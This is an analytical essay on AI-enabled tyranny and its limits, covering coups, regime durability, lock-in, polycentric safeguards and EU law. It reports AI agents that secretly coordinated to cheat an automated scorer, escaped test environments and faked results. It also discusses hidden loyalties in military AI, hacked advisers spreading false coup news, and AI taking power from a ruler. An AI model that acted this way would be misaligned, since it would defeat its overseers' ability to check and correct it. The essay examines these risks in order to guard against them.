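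Coordination matters on the ruler's side too. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argued in 2014 that officers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have won. Forethought imagines a modern version in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it, and every copy tells its user at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Even officers who dislike the plotters would go along if each believed he would be resisting alone. An army whose units used different advisers would be harder to fool.

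Opponents can use AI too, to translate leaflets, plan supplies or check whether an official announcement is true. But they need communication channels that the government can't read or close, and they have to persuade one another to take risks. If a ruler's AI workforce really is obedient, the ruler can give every copy the same order and expect them all to carry it out at once.

### What the ruler would depend on instead

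There is good reason to doubt that AI agents would reliably obey a ruler. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on their tests. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

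METR's account gives a dictator reason to worry about replacing his guards with software, but it gives his subjects little reason for comfort. The agents were not defending anyone's rights, and agents that ignore limits to finish a task might go further than a ruler intended in crushing a protest. A ruler could also seize power with AI that only appears loyal and then lose it to the AI, as Forethought points out, but that would not restore anyone else's freedom.

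AI might also refuse to help. Developers already train models to decline many harmful requests, and they could train them to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally. This could stop an opportunist who has only the standard version of a model, but it gives much less protection against the people who control the training, who can remove the refusals or build a version without them. A soldier who refuses an order acts on a conscience that his commander did not create and cannot remove. The law may also be unclear just when it matters, for example if a president and a court each accuse the other of acting illegally.

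A company can also refuse to supply its model, but that is a weak obstacle when other suppliers are willing, as OpenAI was during Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department.

Physical force is the largest gap in premise 4, because people still have to break down a suspect's door, guard him and repair the vehicles. Suspects are protected because today's robots cannot reliably do this work, and Forethought agrees that matching people at every physical task would take significant technological progress. The cost of robots would not protect them. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The 16 million hours of visits in the example of a million suspects would cost $288 million at $18 an hour or $16 million at $1, and either sum is small for a country of 100 million people.

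A ruler may not need AI that can do everything people do. Drones can kill even if they cannot search a house or run a prison, and a small group could use them to frighten a capital into submission long before it could govern a country without human help. The group would still need electricity workers, tax officials and farmers, and Kapp's four days in Berlin show what can happen when such people refuse to cooperate. But Kapp's opponents did not face weapons that could identify strike leaders and would always fire on command.

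Replacing soldiers also gives more power to the people who maintain the machines. If 500 technicians can disable an army, a ruler has to keep those 500 loyal, and each matters more to him than any one soldier did. He might eventually replace them too, but he would still need advanced chips from a handful of firms. Most rulers would therefore exchange some dependence on their own people for dependence on foreign suppliers, who have no particular reason to protect the population.

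The last obstacle is that rivals may have AI of similar quality. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. It recommends buying military AI from several developers partly because their systems could check one another. At the pace of AI progress in early 2026, a six-month lead would probably not decide a struggle for power, but it could if AI began to improve itself quickly.

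Competition helps most against hidden loyalties and secret armies, which work only if nobody else can detect them. It would help much less against a president whose army had openly bought machines that put his orders first, because he would already have the weapons and would not need better AI than his opponents.

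## Whether an AI-supported tyranny would last or break

According to premise 5, a president who has replaced his soldiers with obedient machines could keep power for a very long time, but premise 1 implies that the society he rules has few reserves left for a shock. Both can be true if a shock harms his subjects without removing him from power. The Kim family, for example, kept power through North Korea's famine. How long an AI-supported tyranny would last therefore depends largely on whether the shocks that break its society would also bring down the regime.

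### How long autocracies have lasted

Most dictatorships since the Second World War have been fairly short-lived. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. In their data, a regime ends when a different group starts choosing the leaders and making the main decisions. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued when Hosni Mubarak took over after Anwar Sadat's murder, but Iran's ended when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979 and began a new autocracy.

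The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military governments and for personalist dictatorships, in which one man decides without a strong party or officer corps to restrain him. Monarchies had about a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year.

More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocratic regime, and the median unbroken stretch of autocratic government lasted 28 years, twice as long as the median regime. The way a regime falls also seems to matter. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, invasions or other force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and her colleagues warn that other differences between the countries may explain this gap. The pattern is still discouraging for anyone who hopes a shock would free the subjects of an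 AI-supported tyranny, because whoever seized the capital would also get the cameras and the machines.

Few of these regimes were totalitarian, and none had modern AI, so the figures give only a starting point.

### What ended totalitarian rule

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. The Nazis had no serious opponents at home once Hitler was dictator, and only military defeat removed them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan doubts that poverty or inefficiency brought them down.

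He thinks the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because new leaders took over. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives soon after Mao's death. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union fell apart. These leaders no longer believed in their regimes enough to keep making the sacrifices they required, partly because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

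A totalitarian government could protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting the country off. Caplan argues that the country would then stop learning from others and fall so far behind that its neighbours could overwhelm it. North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. It has fallen far behind South Korea, yet power has passed twice from father to son, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A tyranny that nobody dares to invade has less need to keep up with its neighbours. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* includes a strong advantage for defenders among the conditions that could stop competition from pushing societies to change.

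Caplan thinks a tyranny would be most likely to last as a totalitarian world government, with no freer country to envy or compete with. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. He thinks better surveillance of the public would add little to a regime's stability, since Stalin's successors kept a whole country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees a greater danger to the regime in an official who hides his doubts until he reaches the top. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people, and drugs that extended a dictator's life would delay the succession.

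Evidence on dictators who die in office seems at first to contradict Caplan. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, finds that such deaths rarely create an opening for regime change. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of the 79 cases between 1946 and 2012, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary of the research. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups took place in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent when autocrats left by other routes. Even personalist regimes survive their leader's death about 80 per cent of the time, says a researcher interviewed for Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023).

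But these studies measure whether the same group still rules, not how harshly it rules, which is Caplan's question. The Soviet regime outlived Stalin by 38 years and Mao's party still governs China, though both became far less deadly. A dictator's death seems unlikely to free his subjects, but it has a better chance of bringing milder rule.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. He calls the exercise guesswork, but by his estimates nearly all the danger comes from political unification.

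Caplan also expected any world government to begin democratically. Bostrom had suggested to him that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop that country from keeping its monopoly long enough to do so. This is less reassuring if AI can speed up its own development.

### Aims that outlive their authors

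AI might solve the problem of succession more directly than brain scans. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all relevant work at least as well as people. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any aims without losing information, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those aims competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

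Preserving information is the easier part. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them and repair any that differ from the majority. If each of seven copies independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption between checks, the chance that four or more are corrupted together is about 1 in 29 billion. The file could be an AI system that understands the founders' aims, rather than a written constitution that later judges could reinterpret. Officials could start a fresh copy whenever they needed to know how those aims applied to a new situation. If the systems doing the daily work seemed to be drifting from those aims, the institution could restart them from the stored original.

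Such an institution would avoid the weaknesses Caplan describes, because its decisions would not pass to an heir or depend on a party elite continuing to believe in them.

But the argument holds only under demanding conditions. The AI must be able to do almost everything that human officials and soldiers do, and it must reliably pursue the aims its makers gave it, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not do. The institution must also be strong enough to defeat any outsider who wants to stop it, so Finnveden and his colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. They claim this would be feasible but do not predict that anyone will do it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges such outcomes not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical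 problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

A ruler would also have to want the tyranny to be permanent. If he can change the machines' orders, his successor can probably change them too, and may loosen control as Gorbachev did. To prevent this, he would have to make the orders permanent, which would bind him as well and preserve any mistake in them. An ageing dictator who cared about his legacy might accept that, but one who mainly enjoyed power probably would not.

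A system with fixed aims can still change its methods. One that existed to keep a party in power could abandon a failed farming policy within a season, and if it planned for thousands of years it would have a strong reason to store grain and keep spare power stations. This is a difficulty for the argument about tyranny, because an AI competent enough to sustain a regime for that long could probably also notice that the society was short of reserves. The longest-lasting tyranny would then be one that had stopped optimising for ordinary years, at least in whatever its survival depended on.

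### Decay without rivals

An AI-supported tyranny might break because nobody corrects the centre's mistakes. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. He thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters because frightened subordinates keep bad news to themselves, though in some ways these governments are better equipped to deal with the disasters they take seriously. In a divided world, a government can at least learn that its policy has failed by seeing a neighbour's succeed. A world government would have no neighbours, and if it relied on one AI model, a flaw in the original would affect every region, however many copies the government kept.

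Hanson asked in 1999 why Vinge's civilisations could not break up into loosely tied parts. He later added, in *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, that a world government might decay even without a sudden failure. He compares it with things that grow rigid as they age. Programmers keep patching a large software system until so many parts depend on one another that each change takes more work, and its owners eventually replace it. Legal codes also become more tangled, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires fall. But whole ecosystems and competitive industries keep renewing themselves, because better variants can displace worse ones. Hanson does not claim to know which pattern a world government would follow, but he thinks people have neglected the risk that it would rot.

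Some of Hanson's evidence is weaker than it looks. Firms slow down as they age, but according to research he cites, their chance of failing does not depend on their age. The emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law, another of Hanson's examples, suggests that a government can sometimes reverse the decay. A 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which Hanson added later, fits his case better. It found that across hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. But those states had neighbours who could conquer them when they weakened.

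Hanson and Caplan agree that a government without rivals could stagnate. Caplan thinks this could make a tyranny more stable, since "avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow when there is nobody to fall behind, but Hanson fears that a rigid system eventually fails. Who is right depends on how often the government faces a problem it has never dealt with. A stagnant world would create fewer such problems itself, such as new weapons. But it would still face new diseases, volcanic eruptions and hidden faults in old software, and its government could look perfectly secure between these events.

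Hanson has since identified a possibility worse than decay: a world government that is competent but has bad values. He admits in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked it. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he connects the two worries, arguing that stronger governance lets a society function with less competition, so it can drift further into dysfunction before anything forces it to change. An AI-supported tyranny might therefore last longer than earlier ones and then fail more completely.

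### When the shock reaches the ruler

In past famines, governments could feed their police and soldiers first, and these men could keep working when the electricity failed. Software used to monitor and guard a population needs power, data centres, working networks and replacement chips. A long blackout could disable it just when people had most reason to revolt. In this respect, AI ties a regime's survival more closely to the infrastructure its subjects use.

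A ruler can loosen that tie by keeping reserves for himself. He could give the security forces their own generators, spare parts and network while leaving hospitals with none, and this would take only a small part of a country's output. The regime could then be resilient while the society remained fragile. Generators would not help against a fault in the software itself. He would also still depend on the few makers of advanced chips, although a large stockpile might last some years.

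### A survival sum with invented risks

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a tyranny can end in any year through a challenge from inside, a failed succession, the action of rivals or a shock that it mishandles. If the yearly risks add up to r and stay constant, half of such regimes will be gone after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r) years

All the risks in the table are invented, but a total of 5 per cent gives a lifetime close to the 14-year median that Geddes and her colleagues found.

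| Case | Internal challenge | Succession | Rivals | Mishandled shocks | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 13.5 years |
| AI protects the ruler from insiders and crowds | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 57 years |
| The same, but the regime handles shocks worse | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 25 years |
| A world state with AI | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5% | 99 years |
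| A world state with AI that handles shocks worse | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 2% | 31 years |

With these numbers, fragility takes away more than half of the extra time that AI gives the regime. In the third case, the tyranny still lasts nearly twice as long as it would have without AI. The risk from shocks would have to rise from 0.5 to 4.3 per cent a year to cancel the gain. Once shocks are the main danger, further control of the population achieves little. Even if the regime in the third case removed every risk from insiders, crowds and successions, its half-life would increase only from 25 to 27 years.

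None of these regimes comes close to lock-in. The world state with a 99-year half-life has about one chance in 1,100 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to keep its total risk below about 0.07 per cent a year, including from dangers nobody has thought of.

The sum is misleading because nobody knows the true risks. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI-supported tyranny would face a yearly risk of 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it would have removed almost every cause of failure and face a yearly risk of only 0.01 per cent. The chance of its lasting a thousand years is then about 9 per cent, although the average yearly risk is still 4.5 per cent. Almost all of that 9 per cent comes from the low-risk case. The short duration of ordinary dictatorships is therefore only weak evidence against lock-in, which depends on whether even one regime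 could remove nearly all the causes of failure together.

A regime's risks also change as it ages. The researcher in Meduza's interview says that personalist rulers are more vulnerable early on, before they have purged their rivals, while the premodern states Scheffer studied became more vulnerable over time. An AI-supported regime might go through both phases, first becoming safer from its enemies and then slowly becoming less able to deal with anything new.

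### Three ways it could end up

Lasting rule requires the most assumptions. The AI must remain obedient and competent, no freer rival can be both willing and able to intervene, and the regime must keep real reserves and correct its own mistakes. A world state would have no rivals by definition, and a single country might deter them with weapons that make invasion too dangerous. A regime that neglects its reserves or cannot recognise its errors may still last for decades, but probably not for centuries.

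Collapse followed by recovery is more likely if the tyranny covers only part of the world and people keep the skills to run essential services without it. The end of the Soviet Union is a fairly mild example. Russian output fell by roughly 40 per cent during the 1990s and men's life expectancy fell by about six years at its worst, but the state survived and could buy food and machinery abroad. Recovery does not guarantee freedom, since many autocracies have been replaced by other autocracies, but it gives people another chance to organise, provided the new rulers cannot switch the old system back on.

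The regime's collapse could itself be the catastrophe if one system controlled food, power and medicine everywhere and nobody knew how to manage without it. Rescuers came to Vinge's Namqem from other stars, but nobody outside could help if a tyranny over the whole Earth collapsed. The regime would probably have made the danger worse by banning independent organisations and private stores, as China did before its famine. The chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes a similar problem with weapons. A government that tries to keep the world safe and unchanging may provoke a backlash, and its restrictions will have left people with little experience of defending themselves against hostile uses of nanotechnology.

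## Whether close coordination needs a single centre

Dividing power among many centres offers some protection against both collapse and tyranny. One failure would not stop them all, so those still working could help the others recover, and one person would find it hard to capture them all. The usual objection is that separate centres duplicate work and coordinate badly. How serious this is depends on how much efficiency a society loses by dividing power, and on what stops somebody from removing the divisions later.

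### Groundwater and police

In a polycentric order, many independent centres of decision coordinate without any one having final authority over everything. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied such arrangements for most of her career. One of her first cases was a groundwater basin on the coast of Los Angeles. Cities, water companies and oil firms together pumped water out faster than it was naturally replaced. Any of them that pumped less mostly saved water for the others, so they all kept pumping while seawater seeped in.

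The cities and companies pumping from the basin remained independent throughout, and no single authority took it over. Some of the pumpers sued the rest in 1945, and many joined an association whose monthly meetings gave them a common set of facts. Most agreed to limits on pumping in the mid-1950s, and a court made limits binding in 1961. Voters created a district that charges pumpers for refilling the basin, and the county injected fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

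Ostrom and her colleagues tested efficiency more directly by comparing large American city police departments with small ones serving similar neighbourhoods. They found no case in which the large department did better overall. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, policing was more efficient where many separate departments did the patrolling but only a few ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. A society can therefore centralise the tasks that gain from size, such as laboratory work, without centralising the rest of policing.

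The water case took 16 years from lawsuit to judgment, even though it had advantages that many problems lack. The pumpers could not move the basin, anyone could meter how much they pumped, and the damage came slowly enough to allow a long dispute. Similar methods would do little against someone building a weapon in secret. The pumpers also needed a court that could bind them all, so a polycentric order still requires authorities with the final say on particular disputes. But Ostrom's cases suggest, in answer to Hanson's 1999 question, that close neighbours can coordinate and stay independent.

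### The narrow corridor

The court's judgment worked because the state could enforce it and the pumpers could defend their interests. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on this kind of balance. Under an "absent Leviathan", the state is too weak to protect people from one another, and under a "despotic Leviathan", people have no protection from it. Free societies lie in a corridor between the two, where state and society grow stronger together.

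In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. They argue that the corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, the right balance differs between countries, and a new technology can strengthen one side before the other adapts. Factories, for example, made mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

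Advanced AI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. On the despotic side, Bullock and colleagues warn of "perfect enforcement". In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as many people do at empty junctions. Police officers overlook most drivers who do this, but a regulator could see that the software did it in every car. If AI made people's minor offences equally visible, a government could punish all of them. On the other side, people could use AI to hide money, invent identities or organise insurgencies, until the state could no longer collect taxes or keep order.

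The corridor is hard to measure. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score the power of the state and of civil society in each period from 1789 to 2020. The model's account of Britain from 1829 to 1838 includes the statement that Acemoglu and Robinson place the country in the corridor, so its scores may partly repeat their judgement instead of testing it. The framework also has no obvious place for AI companies. If an army were secretly loyal to the head of such a company, he would count as part of society, although he could overthrow the state and rule everyone else.

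### Separate records and separate grids

Keeping records apart is the most direct protection against a state that knows too much about its citizens. The tax office, the hospitals and the police each hold their own data, and none may search the others' files without legal grounds. They can still cooperate. If a housing office needs to know whether a family earns less than $30,000, the tax office can answer yes or no without revealing the income. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which add further protection, for example by letting software analyse encrypted data without decrypting it. Estonia's public services have exchanged data between separate databases since 2001, and citizens can check who has looked at many of their records.

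Keeping records separate makes some fraud harder to find, because the fraud shows up only when someone combines the files, and calculations on encrypted data are slow. The greater weakness is that whoever commands all the offices can order them to share. In March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give designated officials access to all their unclassified records, in order to find waste and fraud. Encryption is harder to undo by decree. But Bullock and colleagues also want "authorized privacy piercing" in defined circumstances, and a government that can redefine those circumstances can give itself more access.

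Modular infrastructure protects people against coercion as well as accidents, because a region that can run its own power and water for some weeks has less to fear from whoever controls the national supply. This requires extra capacity. Suppose each of four regions independently has a 10 per cent chance of having a power station out of service at any given time. With two shared spares, they would run short only about 0.4 per cent of the time. To manage alone, each region would need its own spare, making four in total. The regions can still stay connected, so they would seldom have to run alone. This protection fails if every region runs the same control software, or if the centre operates the switches that are supposed to let a region separate.

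### Keeping military AI from obeying one person

Keeping records and grids separate would not stop a president whose military AI obeys only him. Forethought advises buying military AI from several independent developers, which would make it harder for one person to gain that control.

How the army combines the systems matters as much as how many suppliers it has. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5 per cent chance of delivering a system with a hidden loyalty. If each system controls a third of the drones, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least a third will be disloyal, which could be enough for a coup. If every attack instead needs the approval of two systems, the chance that disloyal systems could launch one falls to 0.7 per cent, and even then both would have to serve the same plotter.

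This would slow the army's decisions, require more testing and create the risk that honest systems disagree in an emergency. Forethought points out that the protection also disappears if all the suppliers rely on AI from one developer. The errors that language models share would weaken it too.

Forethought also wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Orders would pass through several officials, and judges might be able to veto them. But in the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch, because planners feared that getting a second person's approval would take too long. Generals will make the same argument against dividing control of drones among several people.

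Auditors could check an AI system for hidden loyalties before the army uses it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors therefore need this kind of access, which companies are reluctant to give because it exposes trade secrets. The experiment is encouraging, but a plotter whose technology was better than the auditors' could hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid this objective.

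Developers can make tampering harder by giving different teams control of different stages of training and having several people review the code. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store copies in several places. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the model since, though not that it was loyal to begin with.

Models trained to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup would also refuse some legitimate work, because finding a weakness in a computer system looks much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. A plotter could also divide his plan into requests that each look harmless, so Forethought wants reviewers to examine records of use over many sessions. Such reviews come too late when a weapon can do the damage by carrying out a single order. Training models to follow the law also gives little protection when the ruler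 writes the law, and some preparations for a coup may be legal.

The last of these proposals is to share access to the strongest models. Forethought would make strategic advice widely available, so that no leader has much better advice than his opponents. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, let employees and auditors use the models that do AI research, and have several government bodies oversee the development of weapons. Sharing takes time and increases the risk of theft. It could also fail unnoticed if everyone with access belonged to the same party.

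For similar reasons, Forethought advises against merging the leading developers into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. It concedes that a single project might face less pressure to race and could guard its models better. But outsiders would find it very hard to check such a project because they wouldn't understand its technology well enough.

A leader who wants power can try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. This is persuasive, since even a safeguard that only makes a coup slow and visible will deter an opportunist. Forethought also argues that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract, need another party's consent to change. This is less persuasive, because a leader may be able to find a different supplier, as the US defence department could turn to OpenAI when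 it could not rewrite Anthropic's terms.

### What European law forbids

A law can bind every supplier, so a government cannot avoid it by changing companies. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 5 bans some uses of AI. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists the conditions for each ban. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. Using AI to read emotions at work or in schools is also banned, except for medical or safety reasons.

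The Act also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, but with substantial exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

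The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, which is when someone would insert a hidden loyalty.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, they kept all the existing bans and added two, which concern sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026. But the amendments delayed the rules for many "high-risk" systems by 16 months, including those for systems that identify people from recorded footage. Until December 2027, the Act itself would not stop police from filming a demonstration and identifying the participants the next day, though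 other laws might.

Hungary tested these limits in 2025. Its parliament allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on whether the matching counted as live. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not punish the participants. The size of the crowd seems to have protected them at least as well as Article 5 of the Act did. Companies that break the Act's bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

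### AI in the hands of citizens

The remedies so far restrain the people who control AI, but AI might also strengthen everyone else. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) describes a hopeful future in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge. Ordinary internet searches improved it about as much, so the experiment doesn't show that AI gives citizens an advantage over officials that they lacked before.

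His other example is Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to search the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. A few volunteers could now do checks that would once have taken a large staff. But AI only makes existing freedoms more useful. Rosie depends on parliament publishing its members' expenses, and on people being able to accuse politicians in public without going to prison.

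Page adds that citizens' AI must serve each user's interests, with little central influence over what it tells them. He also describes an opposite future where a state assigns an AI agent to watch every citizen and monitors people's conversations with AI. The same assistant could contribute to either future. When someone asks it to investigate a minister, her request creates a record of that interest, which whoever runs the assistant may be able to read.

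Open-weight models reduce this danger, because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model and anyone with suitable computers can run it privately. They also make a monopoly harder to keep. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points.

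The actual lag may be longer than that estimate. The same 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. It also notes that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on the private tests.

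Even if open models lag by eight months, citizens would have tools that only the leading companies had the year before. But an activist group might run an open model on a few machines, while a government with large data centres could run millions of copies. Open models therefore spread knowledge and skill more evenly than they spread power. They also help governments that could not have built their own, including repressive ones.

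### When wide access increases the demand for control

A model that anyone can download is also available to terrorists and criminals. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a commentary on the paper by Bullock and colleagues, quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that "AI proliferation to rogue actors could enable widespread catastrophe". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced chips and keep them from hostile states. Once a dangerous model is public, nobody can recall it, and governments can only watch the people, chips and laboratories that might put it to use. The vulnerable world hypothesis implies that spreading such capabilities to prevent tyranny would strengthen the case for monitoring everybody.

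Forethought's answer is to decide separately for each capability, but a general model has many capabilities. The model that helps a citizen understand a budget may also help someone grow a virus. Developers can partly separate these capabilities. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models still lacked this knowledge after considerable further training on such material, and their performance on other subjects was about the same. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and larger models might work out some of it.

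Open models' lag behind closed models also gives defenders some time. If a new closed model can find flaws in hospital software, its developer can help hospitals repair them before an open model can find them too. Four months may be enough for an urgent software update, but it is far too little for building vaccine factories. A longer lag would give defenders more time, but it would also leave the leading companies further ahead of everyone who might need to check them.

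### Competing with tighter rivals

Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that more efficient forms of organisation will always outcompete looser ones. The threat to a dispersed society depends on whether its safeguards take a fixed share of its output or slow its growth. Suppose that separate records, spare power stations and duplicate AI suppliers use up 3 per cent of a country's output. If the country still grows as fast as an otherwise identical rival, it stays 3 per cent behind. If the safeguards instead cut its growth from 3 per cent a year to 2, it will be 39 per cent behind after 50 years.

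Most of these designs seem to have the first kind of drawback, and a country that accepts it can still defend itself, especially with allies. Bullock and colleagues also point out that free societies have generally been richer, more inventive and better at correcting their mistakes than others. That record comes from a time when growth depended on educated and willing workers, so it may be a poor guide to an economy run largely by AI.

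Restrictions on AI research are more likely to be the second kind of cost. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a country that slows down for audits could fall behind permanently unless its rivals slow down too. Its government would have a strong reason to merge the developers and promise to separate them after the race. The United States returned its car factories to civilian production when the Second World War ended, but its leaders depended on voters, soldiers and workers who wanted normal life back. The head of a successful AI project might depend on such people much less.

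## How serious a catastrophic risk this is

A government that merges its AI developers to win a race and never separates them has put great power in very few hands, but it has not yet caused a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that concentrated power alone establishes neither catastrophe nor a permanent loss of human control. Anyone who predicts such an outcome must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why every means of correcting it fails. Premise 5 claims that both happen, so it needs evidence for both.

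### What would make a tyranny a catastrophe of the first rank

How bad a tyranny is depends on how many people it rules, how badly it treats them, how long it lasts and whether anyone can still end it. North Korea's has been severe and has lasted nearly 80 years, but it rules only about one person in 300. Mao ruled more than a fifth of humanity, and tens of millions died of famine under him, but his successors changed course within a few years of his death. Both are catastrophes by any ordinary standard, but the world outside North Korea could carry on, and China could recover after Mao.

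The philosopher Toby Ord set a higher bar in *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse without recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible state with no way out. Ord distinguishes three kinds of dystopia by who wants them. In the first, nobody wants it, but competition traps everyone in it. In the second, a small group wants it and forces it on the rest. In the third, most people want it because they are mistaken about what is good. A lasting AI-supported tyranny would be of the second kind, though according to the consent claim it could begin with the public's approval.

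In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) applies Ord's definition to regimes that need not be cruel. He argues that a world permanently run by totalitarian states, monopolies or a few superpowers would probably miss the flourishing future it could otherwise have had. On this view, even a fairly mild permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe. Whether a tyranny counts as one depends almost entirely on whether it is permanent. The size of the loss depends on how good the alternative would have been, which is very hard to judge.

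Permanence is also the hardest part to establish. In 1980 communists had ruled Russia for 63 years and few people expected that to end soon, but they lost power 11 years later. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove it never will.

Sienicki and Sienicki's category for such cases, permanent human disempowerment, doesn't fit tyranny well. It means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, but a world dictator is human and would have a great deal of influence while everyone else had none. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, which is the central issue in a tyranny. Ord's second kind of dystopia describes tyranny better.

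Two probabilities therefore matter: the chance that a major AI-supported tyranny arises, and the chance that, if one does, nobody can ever end it. To use invented figures, if the first were 20 per cent this century and the second 2 per cent, the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia would be 0.4 per cent. AI-supported tyranny could thus be a serious danger to hundreds of millions of people and still be unlikely to ruin humanity's future permanently.

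### What experts have estimated

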